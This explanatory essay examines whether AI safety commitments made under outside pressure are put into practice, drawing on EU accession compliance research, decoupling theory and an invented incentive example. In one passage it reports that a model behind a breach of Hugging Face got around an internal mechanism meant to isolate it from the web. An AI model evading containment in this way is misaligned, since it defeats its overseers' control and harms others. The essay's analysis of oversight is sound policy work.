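# When AI safety commitments demanded from outside are carried out, and when they stay on paper

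## What counts as implementing a safety commitment?

AI companies, and the governments that regulate them, make many of their safety promises because someone outside asks. A regulator writes a rule, a partner government circulates a declaration, a large customer wants an assurance before it buys, or investors ask what could go wrong. An externally demanded commitment is a promise or rule that an organisation or state adopts for this reason. Some of these commitments change what engineers and officials do, while others change only documents. Political scientists have traced the same split in countries that adopted European Union rules in order to join, and management scholars have traced it in firms that adopted standards to satisfy buyers. The AI record is shorter and, for most purposes, begins in 2023.

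### One promise, followed to the end

A promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, for example, has five stages: outsiders demand the test, the developer agrees to it, the developer sets internal rules and assigns staff, the staff carry out the test, and the test reduces risk. The process can fail at any stage, and outsiders can see some stages much better than others.

The US government made an early demand for safety commitments, and in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), several AI companies promised to red-team their new models, which means that people attack a model to find out what harm it could do. Among other things, the testers check whether the model makes biological weapons easier to develop. The promise applies only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples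 of that frontier. Anyone can read the text, but which models it covers depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, most leading models since then need the test. If the frontier moves with the market, a company that releases the year's second-best model doesn't have to test it.

Only the government and the companies involved have seen the text of some demands, so nobody else can hold a company to them. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter in September 2026 asking President Trump to release the government's voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced AI systems.

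Adoption is signing, publishing or enacting the commitment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to promises that went further than the American list. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, the signatories would assess severe risks before deployment, set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. This stage is the easiest to complete and to observe, since signatures and dated files are public, but companies may still not complete it. By December 2025 twenty companies had signed, while METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks.

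Then someone inside the company has to be responsible for the test. The Seoul signatories promised to assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources". The company must also decide which result counts as alarming and who can hold back a release. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR surveyed, sets a fairly exact threshold for biology. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. Outsiders can read such a threshold, but they rarely learn how many people run the tests or whether the head of safety has ever overruled the head of product.

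Practice means running the test itself. Staff test the model that the company is about to release, push hard enough to bring out what it can do, finish before the launch date, and act on the result. A gentle test, or one on an early version of the model, produces a report that looks much the same as a report on a rigorous test. An outsider can look at the safety report that accompanies a release, its date, and what external testers say about their access. The newest American commitments show the difference between preparation and practice. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 have until 31 December to hire an external auditor (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), but the auditor has no deadline for finishing an audit.

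The last stage is the effect on risk. Even a faithful test may not reduce risk, because it may miss the dangerous ability, or the safeguard that follows it may fail. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had got around an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, cites the case as evidence that existing guardrails do not always work. Outsiders can directly observe almost nothing at this stage except incidents like this, and a year without one is weak evidence that the test reduced risk, because the worst accidents would be rare with or without it.

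Implementation means doing what the commitment says, both in daily work and when doing so is against the company's interests. It is the fourth stage, after adoption, such as signing the commitment, and preparation, such as setting up a safety team. A company that tests on schedule in quiet months has not yet shown that it will do the harder part, which is keeping the commitment when a test result is bad and a competitor has just launched.

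### Names for the gaps

Research on organisations has two terms for breaks in this chain. Policy-practice decoupling means that an organisation does not carry out its stated policy, as when a company promises to test every model before release but ships one untested. Means-ends decoupling means that an organisation carries out its policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose, as when the company runs every test it promised but none of them can detect the ability that later causes harm.

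Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that scholars had overlooked the second gap because they focused so heavily on the first. Bromley and Powell considered the second gap more common and more consequential. In organisations with this gap, they wrote, managers try to monitor work whose link to its purpose is unclear, so internal structures grow more complicated, reform never ends, and resources are diverted from the core goal. An AI company with this gap would have a growing evaluation department and longer reports every year, but its models would be no safer than before.

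The two gaps are connected. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022), a systematic review of the decoupling literature, describes how growing outside monitoring pushes organisations from symbolic adoption into real effort, after which a gap can reappear between the effort and the goal. In one of its examples, the British police adopted part-time working but ended up with only slightly more part-time posts. Much of this literature is conceptual, so it supports the mechanism better than it supports any claim about how often the mechanism operates. The mechanism is still a reason for care with verification, which means checking by someone other than the committed party that a commitment is carried out. An auditor may confirm that a company ran its tests without learning whether the tests served their goal.

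Researchers who study the European Union use "transposition" to mean writing an EU directive into national law. Transposition is shallow when practice does not follow, as when a parliament copies a workplace safety directive into the statute book but funds no inspectors. They use "backsliding" to mean weakening or undoing a rule or practice after it has been adopted, as when a government sets up an anti-corruption agency before joining the EU and strips the agency of its powers afterwards. A company can also backslide by rewriting its safety framework, though not every rewrite weakens it. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches, provided that they explain the changes publicly.

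None of these terms implies bad faith. A gap can arise because a company is unwilling to act, for example if it never meant to delay a product. A company may also be unable to act. The 2023 White House text describes the evaluation of model safety as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a company may want a good test for biological risk but not have one. Unclear wording can also cause a gap. xAI's framework, in METR's excerpt, outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", and it is hard to see what would breach that.

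From outside, all these cases can look the same, as a model on the market without an adequate test, but they call for different remedies. A fine may move an unwilling company, but it will not produce a test that scientists have yet to devise. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) found similar variety in 17 multinational corporations, based on 359 interviews with people inside and outside the firms. Firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded locally, without firm-wide coordination, the gap between policy and practice was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged unintentionally.

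### The commitments that recur

Five sets of AI commitments make up most of the record.

- The 2023 White House commitments are voluntary promises on testing, security and public reporting, which the companies intended to keep until regulation on the same subjects took effect.
- The 2024 Seoul commitments are voluntary promises to set risk thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep its risks below them.
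- The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission offers its Safety and Security chapter as a set of concrete practices for the most advanced models.
- California's SB 53, a state law from September 2025, obliges developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for their frontier models.
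- The 2026 White House Accord is a voluntary agreement between the Trump administration and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

Most items on this list involve a safety framework, a company's published document on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do at set danger thresholds. A typical framework names the abilities that worry the company, usually help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. It sets a threshold for each ability, describes the tests, and links the thresholds to protective measures. These measures are security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained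 model, which a thief could copy and run) and limits on what users can get the model to do.

METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements. All twelve had measures against misuse after deployment, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updates. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven included a stated intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. This is a serious omission in the other five, because a weak test can make any model score below its threshold. These counts cover only what the frameworks contain, and separate scorecards assess whether the companies have acted on them.

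SB 53 turns the later stages of the chain into legal duties. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must describe the internal governance that ensures its framework is carried out. It must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its own compliance, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The rule against misleading statements matters because companies are the main source of information about what they do in-house.

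### Who asks, and what they can withhold

The parties that make these demands differ a great deal in how they can reward or pressure companies. The European Commission has the most direct power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models and have models recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign the Code also get "increased trust" from the Commission, according to its *General FAQ*, while the rest must demonstrate compliance by other means. California can impose civil penalties, which the state's Attorney General enforces, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) noted when the governor signed SB 53.

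The White House mostly bargains with AI companies by holding back regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The Accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so the administration can withdraw that restraint. It is unclear how seriously the companies take the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. The White House can also ask for access to models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of theirs with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests them before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model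 AI Programs with White House*.

Customers can withhold contracts, and they have begun to shape their own standards. Deutscher reported that in 2025 the startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits with input from more than 250 executives at large American companies. Investors can withhold capital, at least while a company still needs to raise it. In September 2026, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

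Governments also face demands for safety commitments, mostly from one another. The UK government announced that 27 nations had agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks. A partner government can offer cooperation and standing in return for such a promise, but it has little to withdraw if the promise isn't kept.

### Why compare AI with EU accession

Conditionality means making a reward, such as membership or funds, depend on the adoption of rules. The enlargement of the European Union is a major modern example. A candidate country had to write a large body of EU law into its national law, and it joined only after the Commission had inspected its progress for years. Ten countries joined in 2004, Bulgaria and Romania in 2007, and Croatia in 2013. After a country joined, the EU could no longer withhold membership, and the EU treaties contain no procedure for expelling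 a member. Researchers can therefore compare how the same state applies the same rules before and after the largest incentive disappears.

AI offers no experiment as clean as that, but the incentives are similar. A company that signs a voluntary accord gets much of the credit on the day it signs, and the hard part comes later. In one respect, its incentive to follow through is weaker than that of the candidate countries, which had to pass years of inspection before they got the reward.

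The comparison between states and firms has limits. A ministry that wants to apply a directive depends on parliament, judges and local officials, and the work takes years. A chief executive can set up a testing team within weeks and dissolve it as quickly. A firm can also lose customers to a rival that skipped the test, while a country applying food hygiene rules faces no closely comparable pressure.

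EU law is also enforceable in court. If a member state breaks it, the Commission can open an infringement procedure, which may end in fines from the EU's Court of Justice. So new members lost one incentive to comply but still faced possible fines. If they turn out to have kept their rules, that is weak evidence that companies will keep a promise that courts can't enforce, such as the Accord. It is more relevant to SB 53 and to the AI Act duties that the Code helps companies meet.

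AI also changes faster than most of what the EU regulates. The 2023 White House text used GPT-4 and Claude 2 as its examples of frontier models. METR's first survey of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. Sixteen months later there were twelve, some already in a second or third version. California's legislature anticipated the problem and required a state department to review the law's definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 2027. Without such revisions, a company can comply fully with a commitment whose tests no longer fit the models it sells.

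## Why adopt a rule and not carry it out?

Researchers give four main explanations for why a government or company adopts a rule and then doesn't carry it out. It may benefit from signing but not from complying. It may want the respectability that comes with having the right offices and documents. It may be unable to do what it promised, or unsure what it promised. Or the people inside it may never have come to believe the rule is right. An outsider who wants the rule carried out needs to know which explanation applies, because each calls for a different remedy.

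### Adopting rules for a reward

*Governance by Conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) drew on case studies from many countries and policy areas and concluded that an "external incentives model" best explained which EU rules candidate countries adopted. The model treats accession as a bargain in which the EU sets conditions and offers a reward, from technical help to full membership. The government accepts if it values the reward more than it minds meeting the conditions. If it falls short, the EU usually just withholds the reward.

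In *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017) set out when this works. The reward should be large, tangible and close in time. Membership brings money and votes, so it moves governments more than praise does, but a government will put off a difficult reform if membership is many years away. The conditions should be clear, because a government that doesn't know what the EU wants will delay, do too little or do the wrong thing. The burdens at home should also be bearable, including lost votes and coalition partners, resistance from anyone with the power to block a reform, and shortages of money or expertise. In *The External Incentives Model Embedded*, Buscaneanu and Li (2024) applied the model to five countries further east and split these burdens into domestic transformation costs and regulatory costs.

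Credibility matters most. The government must believe both that the EU will refuse a country that fails the conditions and that it will reward one that meets them. The EU can easily turn away a country it hardly needs, so its bargaining power makes the threat more believable, but it also gives that country reason to doubt that it will ever get in. Macedonia (now North Macedonia) applied in 2004 and passed a great deal of legislation to match EU rules. The European Commission repeatedly recommended opening negotiations, but Greece vetoed them in a dispute over the country's name, and from 2010 the reforms slowed. Croatia, whose reward was believable and imminent, cooperated with the international tribunal when the EU made the start of negotiations depend on the arrest of one general suspected of war crimes.

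Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier have since revised their model. They originally assumed that every EU condition was a burden on the government at home, since it would otherwise have adopted the rule unprompted. They now accept that a government may welcome a condition because it can use the EU's demand to defeat opponents of a reform it already wanted. They also now treat clarity as a secondary influence. The model has the most difficulty explaining the years after accession, when the EU could no longer threaten exclusion and had only weaker sanctions. It implied that compliance would deteriorate, but the new members complied with single-market rules well enough that Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier called their record "puzzling".

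In the journal version of that paper, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2019) also concede that the model's conditions are so abstract that researchers have to specify them for each setting before they can test them well, and that the model assumes favourable background conditions it doesn't spell out. The abstraction is a weakness because, unless someone measures the burden of compliance independently, a researcher can always infer afterwards that the reward outweighed it wherever a government complied. The background conditions matter for AI because a company may lack a reliable test however much it spends. Still, the central claim has some statistical support. *Coming together or drifting apart?*, a comparison of countries across Eastern Europe, found that accession conditionality had a robust effect on democracy and effective government.

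### An invented example in numbers

Suppose a regulator asks an AI company to promise a demanding safety test and offers a reward worth 10 in return. The numbers here are invented. Adopting the promise on paper costs the company 1. Carrying it out costs 6 more, mostly in staff time and delayed releases.

If the regulator pays companies when they sign, a company that signs and does nothing gains 9, while one that signs and tests gains 3. Both do better than a company that refuses, so everyone signs. A company that has signed does better by testing only if the expected penalty for not testing, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the company, is more than 6. A fine of 20 is enough if that chance exceeds 30%, but a fine of 6 is never enough.

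The regulator could instead take back the reward from any company it catches with a paper-only promise. If the chance of catching it is p, the paper-only company expects to gain 10(1 − p) − 1, while the company that tests still gains 3. Testing is therefore more profitable when p exceeds 60%. This threshold is the cost of practice divided by the reward, so a reward of 20 would lower it to 30%. A larger reward doesn't help if the regulator pays it on signature and never takes it back. The company would then gain 19 without testing and 13 with it, and the gap would still be 6.

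Doubts about the regulator's promise raise the threshold. If the company sees only an 80% chance that the regulator will pay, the reward is worth 8, and the chance of getting caught must exceed 75% for it to test. If it thinks the chance of payment is below 70%, the reward is worth less than the 7 that signing and testing cost together, and the company won't test however strict the inspections are. Delay has a similar effect. At an interest rate of 10%, a reward of 10 is worth about 7.5 today if it arrives in three years, but only 6.8 if it arrives in four.

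Once the regulator has paid the 10 and cannot take it back, that money no longer affects the company's decision. Suppose the test costs 2 a year to continue. The company will pay this only if stopping would cost it more, for example in fines, lost customers or staff who resign. The penalty need not come from whoever made the original demand. Dai, for instance, has studied domestic enforcement in international regimes that have no formal enforcement provisions. Continuing is also cheaper than starting, because the company has already built its testing system, and this may be one reason some practices continue after the reward ends.

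### Offices and documents for show

The example assumes that the regulator wants to know whether the test takes place. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, doubted that outsiders usually want to know such things. They argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because society sees these as marks of a properly run organisation, whether or not they help with the work. An organisation without them looks negligent, and adopting them brings legitimacy, which in turn brings money, staff and some protection from blame.

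Safety was among their examples. Firms need safety rules, safety departments and No Smoking signs, "regardless of their enforcement", to avoid charges of negligence or even closure by the state. Economic analysis can also protect a firm. Even if nobody there reads or believes it, it reassures investors and, after a failure, lets managers show they followed a prudent procedure.

Meyer and Rowan also explained why the work doesn't change to match the documents. General rules often fit particular jobs badly, and rules from different outsiders conflict. If managers enforced all of them, the work would suffer, and if they checked openly, they would create a public record of inconsistency. So they leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and turn inspection into a ceremony. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments often accept credentials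 at face value, because this is more predictable than checking. In the invented example, the regulator decides how likely it is to catch a paper-only company. On Meyer and Rowan's account, both the company and the regulator have reasons to keep that chance low.

An organisation that adopts a rule without carrying it out isn't necessarily being cynical. Meyer and Rowan thought that displays of confidence commit employees to making things work behind the scenes, so an organisation may do good work that differs from what its documents describe. They took no position on whether such organisations are less effective overall.

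Meyer and Rowan expected the gap between rules and practice to be widest where outsiders can't easily judge the product. What a school has taught, for example, is much harder to inspect than a car. The safety of an advanced AI model is also hard to judge, since even specialists disagree about how to measure it. On this theory, AI companies would publish similar frameworks but differ a lot in their actual testing. Meyer and Rowan offered propositions and research ideas but no data of their own, and outsiders may have been easier to satisfy when they wrote. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* describes a growing emphasis on accountability and transparency since then, which makes it harder to adopt a rule without carrying it out.

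### Unable to comply, or unsure how

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assumed that states generally intend to keep their treaties. They admitted that nobody can prove this or its opposite, but they gave reasons to find it plausible. Officials can't reweigh the pros and cons of every rule each day, so they follow the rules by default. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and they feel some obligation to obey the law. They allowed for exceptions, such as a government that signs a human rights treaty to please an audience, with little intention of carrying it out. But Chayes and Chayes attributed most apparent breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, and the time that social and economic change takes.

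Capacity matters more for some promises than for others. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% means changing what power stations and drivers do, which takes legislation, scientific judgement, competent officials and money. A promise to find out whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon also depends heavily on capacity.

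Chayes and Chayes took several examples of ambiguity from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. The treaty required certain radars to be "on the periphery of the national territory". The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this silence contributed to the Soviet decision to build another about 700 kilometres inside the border. The Reagan administration set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check each missile-defence test against detailed internal rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously and concluded that the tests complied. But the rules were secret, and the design limits that made a test compliant were not necessarily visible from outside, so a Soviet observer had no way to tell compliance from a breach. More detailed wording doesn't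 always help, because precision creates its own loopholes.

Scholars of this management school favour better ways to settle disputes over what an agreement means, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They regard punishment as costly, hard to organise and seldom useful. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) defended the rival enforcement view that a demanding agreement needs a credible penalty because cheating on it is tempting.

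Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence for their view. For more than two decades, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran far above the limit. In 1978 the regime switched to requiring a particular kind of ballast tank, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Management scholars treat this as a model of their approach. Downs and colleagues pointed out that ports could now detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which would cost its operator some $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine. The new rule made cheating easier to see and more expensive, so the case can't show which change mattered more. It does suggest that an outsider should ask for something an inspector can see.

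The incentives model can account for part of the management view. In the invented example, if technical help cuts the cost of carrying out the rule from 6 to 3, complying becomes worthwhile for the company once the chance of getting caught exceeds 30%, rather than 60%. Ambiguity is harder to account for, because a company that believes it has complied doesn't weigh the penalty.

### Coming to believe in the rule

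Socialisation is the process by which people come to see a rule as proper. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier describe a version of it, the social learning model, as a rival to their own. In that model, a government adopts EU rules because it accepts the EU's authority and finds the rules legitimate. Its officials consider what someone in their position ought to do before they consider what would be advantageous.

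Commitment to a rule may start with the people who write it. The officials who drafted the postwar trade agreement GATT went on to attend its meetings for most of a decade, Chayes and Chayes noted, and many would have felt its failure as their own. Routine then helps keep the rule in force, because anyone in a bureaucracy who proposes to break an established rule has to argue against it. In the invented example, a company may go on paying 2 a year for a test that no outsider checks, because its engineers would object and make it harder to stop.

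Evidence for socialisation is hard to collect because a government that complies for a reward has every reason to say it believes in the rule. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that social learning mattered mostly where the EU had not made membership conditional on the rules. Simmons observed in a review of research on compliance that scholars who stress shared norms hardly rule out coercion as a way to spread them. A government could therefore adopt a rule to meet a condition and later follow it out of habit.

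The four explanations are easiest to tell apart when circumstances change. The table shows what each implies if nothing else is going on.

| Explanation | Outsiders inspect more | Outsiders give money and expertise | The reward is already in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| External incentives | Practice improves if getting caught is costly | Practice improves if the help makes it cheap enough | Practice lapses unless stopping is costly |
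| Structure for legitimacy | The organisation produces more documents and ceremony | New offices appear and the work stays much the same | Little changes, since there was little practice |
| Management problems | Inspectors find faults but don't cure them | Practice improves | Practice continues as far as capacity allows |
| Socialisation | Little changes, since people comply unwatched | Practice improves if contact with the helpers changes minds | Practice continues |

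Real cases mix these causes, and a company may fit one row for its biological tests and another for its security. The last column is the most useful for distinguishing incentives from socialisation, and also where the incentives model did worse than Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier expected.

### What a high compliance rate proves

Management scholars supported their view by pointing out that states keep most of their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes breaches. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly choose ones that require little of them. They illustrated this with a story about a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She counts the mistakes at concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, and finds about the same low number in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras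 in her district may have switched to easier pieces.

Downs and colleagues defined the depth of a treaty as how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without one. States are more tempted to cheat on deeper treaties, so those treaties need heavier punishment. In one version of their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each country threatens two periods of retaliation, but even a threat to retaliate forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. They cited the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer as an example of a shallow treaty, because most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it.

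The same argument applies to the invented company. Suppose one developer would run the safety test even without the commitment, so complying requires nothing extra. It will sign and comply however rarely the regulator inspects, and its record will be perfect even though the commitment did not change its behavior.

Downs and colleagues conceded that their measure of depth was crude, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. They also conceded that some arms agreements from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement, though they suspected that the fall of the Soviet system explained those cuts better than the treaties did. And they thought that changes in technology, prices and ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

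One of the two main replies to the selection argument is that a shallow promise can be a useful start. Chayes and Chayes had already argued that when states won't accept a strict rule, a looser one may begin "increasingly serious and concerted attention to the problem", and that negotiation can change what governments see as their interests. This is possible, but a promise that stays shallow for years is evidence against it.

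The other reply came from a dispute about the International Monetary Fund. States that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. Simmons had earlier found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) suspected that the treaty mostly attracted states that were already giving up restrictions. Among eventual signatories, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they signed, partly because the Fund discouraged states from signing earlier. After correcting for hidden differences between signatories and other states, von Stein concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

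Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Usually only governments that expect to comply will sign, but a government that has signed risks its reputation if it is later tempted to break the treaty and does so. The treaty may even cause reforms that come before signing, since a government that plans to sign has a reason to prepare. Simmons and Hopkins also disputed von Stein's statistics. They said that von Stein's method gave an effect of 13 points, and that most of the difference from the original 27 came from how the two models handled time. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they found an effect close to the original.

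The estimate therefore depends heavily on the method, and this dispute doesn't settle how much Article VIII constrained anyone. It is more certain that a treaty may still affect the states that join it, even if they join because they are already willing to comply. For AI commitments, a list of signatories that kept their word is weak evidence that the commitments changed their behavior unless we know what each company was doing before it signed. If a company knew for a year that the demand was coming, the comparison has to start before that year.

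## Did new EU members keep the rules they adopted to join?

Eight formerly communist countries joined the European Union in May 2004, along with Malta and Cyprus. Because the EU could no longer keep them out, the external incentives model implied that they would comply less after joining. *After conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2008) checked this prediction against records of infringements of EU law. In the first four years, almost all the new members had better records than almost all the old ones.

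The prediction had been reasonable, and *Compliance after Conditionality* (Sedelmeier, 2016) lists several grounds for it besides the lost incentive. The new members were much poorer than the old ones, so compliance was a heavier burden. Their planned economies had left them far from the single market's rules, which they had taken no part in writing. They also had to build from scratch the offices that apply EU law. *Embracing the EU political authority after accession* (McDonagh, 2011) puts the length of the rules at more than 80,000 pages. Some scholars also suspected that governments would take revenge for years of inspection by neglecting EU law as soon as they safely could.

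New members also had reasons to follow the rules at first. A newcomer to any international organisation needs to show the other members that it keeps its word, and the accession treaty let the Commission exclude a new member from some benefits of the single market during its first three years if it failed to apply the rules properly. A few years of compliance would therefore have been weak evidence against the prediction, so it matters how long the good record lasted.

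### Counting infringements

An infringement procedure starts with a letter from the Commission. If that doesn't settle the matter, the Commission issues a Reasoned Opinion and can then refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. Researchers often count Reasoned Opinions. These counts leave out disputes resolved early but include many serious cases that never become political enough to reach the court.

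Sedelmeier (2009) ranked the member states by their Reasoned Opinions and court referrals from 2005 to 2009. Lithuania had the fewest and Italy the most. The average for the eight post-communist members was lower than the figure for every old member except Denmark. The Czech Republic and Poland had the worst records of the eight, but still did better than the average old member. Sedelmeier's later count, which runs to 2010, had similar results.

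Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017), in *Larger and more law abiding?*, went back much further, using a database of more than 12,000 cases, starting in 1978, in which the Commission had issued a Reasoned Opinion. They extended it to 2015. Raw numbers from different decades are hard to compare, because the number of EU laws that a country could break grew more than tenfold between 1978 and 2010, and the Commission changed how it pursued cases. So for each year they divided the new members' average by the median for existing members. They used the median because a few old members, especially Italy, had records bad enough to distort a mean. They followed each group for ten years, starting in its second year of membership, because a case takes time to reach the Reasoned Opinion stage.

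| Joined | Wealth and administrative capacity | Support for the EU | Strict conditions before entry | Infringements compared with old members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973: UK, Denmark, Ireland | Mostly high | Mostly low | No | Fewer |
| 1980s: Greece, Spain, Portugal | Low | High | No | More, and over twice as many by the sixth year |
| 1995: Austria, Finland, Sweden | High | Mostly low | No | Fewer |
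| 2004 and 2007: ten post-communist countries, Malta, Cyprus | Mostly low | High | Yes | Fewer |

None of the usual explanations fits all four rows. Differences in wealth and administrative competence can explain why the southern countries did badly, but the eastern countries should then have done badly too. If support for the EU explained compliance, the southern countries should have done well and the UK and Denmark badly, which is the reverse of what happened. A poor reputation should harm large states less, yet the UK had one of the lowest infringement rates. The southern and eastern groups are alike in most respects that theorists care about, but one obvious difference is that the EU put the eastern countries through a long, strict programme of conditions and inspections before admitting them.

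Compliance varied among the eastern members. Lithuania, Latvia and Slovakia had some of the best records in the EU. The Czech Republic improved markedly after 2010, while Poland became one of the laggards.

One simpler explanation Börzel and Sedelmeier considered for the eastern record is a honeymoon period, in which the Commission goes easy on newcomers or the newcomers make a special effort. They found signs of this in the southern group, which fell behind the old members only in its fourth year, and in the 1995 group. But after the first few years, the earlier groups' records stayed fairly stable. The eastern record worsened somewhat in the last year of the data, mainly because the other members had improved. The data end in 2015, so they cover little of the second decade.

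The other explanation, that the eastern countries had negotiated exemptions and so had fewer rules to break, is weak. They did get some exemptions, but these increased less as a share of EU law than in the 1973 and 1995 enlargements. Many also protected the old members, for example by letting them keep their labour markets closed to eastern workers for a time, which didn't make it easier for a new member like Slovakia to comply.

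### Two legacies of the years before entry

Sedelmeier proposed that preparing for membership left behind two things that kept working after the countries joined, one of which was administrative machinery. The candidates had to write an enormous amount of EU law into national law within a few years, and their ordinary ministries and parliaments were too slow. So governments put the work under central control, set up offices to track every commitment and check the quality of each draft, and used fast-track procedures to get around parliament. Researchers described the offices that dealt with the EU as "islands of excellence" in otherwise weak administrations, and one comparison found the best of them as good as their counterparts in advanced older member states. After accession, governments cut some of these offices back, to varying degrees.

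The other legacy, Sedelmeier argued, was a belief that good compliance showed a country deserved to belong. Politicians in the candidate countries learned this over time, as the Commission reported on each candidate's progress every year and the candidates competed for position, even though many of the politicians resented the inspections. The belief should affect only governments that want to be good members, since a government hostile to the EU has no reason to be ashamed of a bad record. Old members had never gone through the process, so a government there could have a terrible record and still consider itself a model European.

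Börzel and Sedelmeier tested whether the pre-accession conditions as a whole made a difference, using figures for every new member in each of its first ten years. They ran three statistical models, each with a different measure of infringements. They ran each model twice, controlling once for wealth and once for the quality of the bureaucracy, because the two are too closely related to include together. In the first model, the conditions had no statistically significant effect. In the second, the effect was significant only when they controlled for wealth. In the third, it was significant both times, but that model counted raw infringements, a measure they say needs caution in comparisons over time.

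The researchers called their evidence preliminary. The models compare countries that faced the conditions with countries that didn't, and nearly all the countries in the first group joined within three years of each other. The estimated effect of the conditions would therefore include the effect of anything else that set that group apart, such as its recent break with communism. Where public support for the EU had a significant effect, it was associated with more infringements rather than fewer.

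In a 2016 paper, Sedelmeier tested the two legacies separately, for the ten countries that joined in 2004 and the 15 older members. Because there were so few countries, he used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis. This method scores each country from 0 to 1 on how far it belongs to a category, such as "good complier" or "powerful state", and then searches for combinations of conditions that reliably go with the outcome.

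New members that complied well tended to have few votes in EU decisions and a government that favoured European integration, along with either strong coordination of EU business or few domestic actors able to block a law. This combination was linked to good compliance with a consistency of 0.87, where 1 would mean no exceptions, and it covered 88% of the good compliance in the group. New members that complied badly tended to have weak coordination and a public with little respect for the law. Among the old members, only a generally capable administration mattered. Their governments' attitudes to the EU made no difference, as Sedelmeier's argument about belief implies.

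The test has serious limits. Sedelmeier had only one measurement of the specialised coordination offices, from around 2007, and it covered only the new members. For the old members he used a general measure of government effectiveness instead, so the test couldn't establish that these offices mattered more than general competence in the new members, or that they mattered less in the old ones. He also set the standard for good compliance separately within each group, so his results help explain why Lithuania did better than Poland but offer only indirect evidence on why both did better than Italy. Finally, the study measured how much governments liked the EU, but not whether officials felt that a breach would disgrace them.

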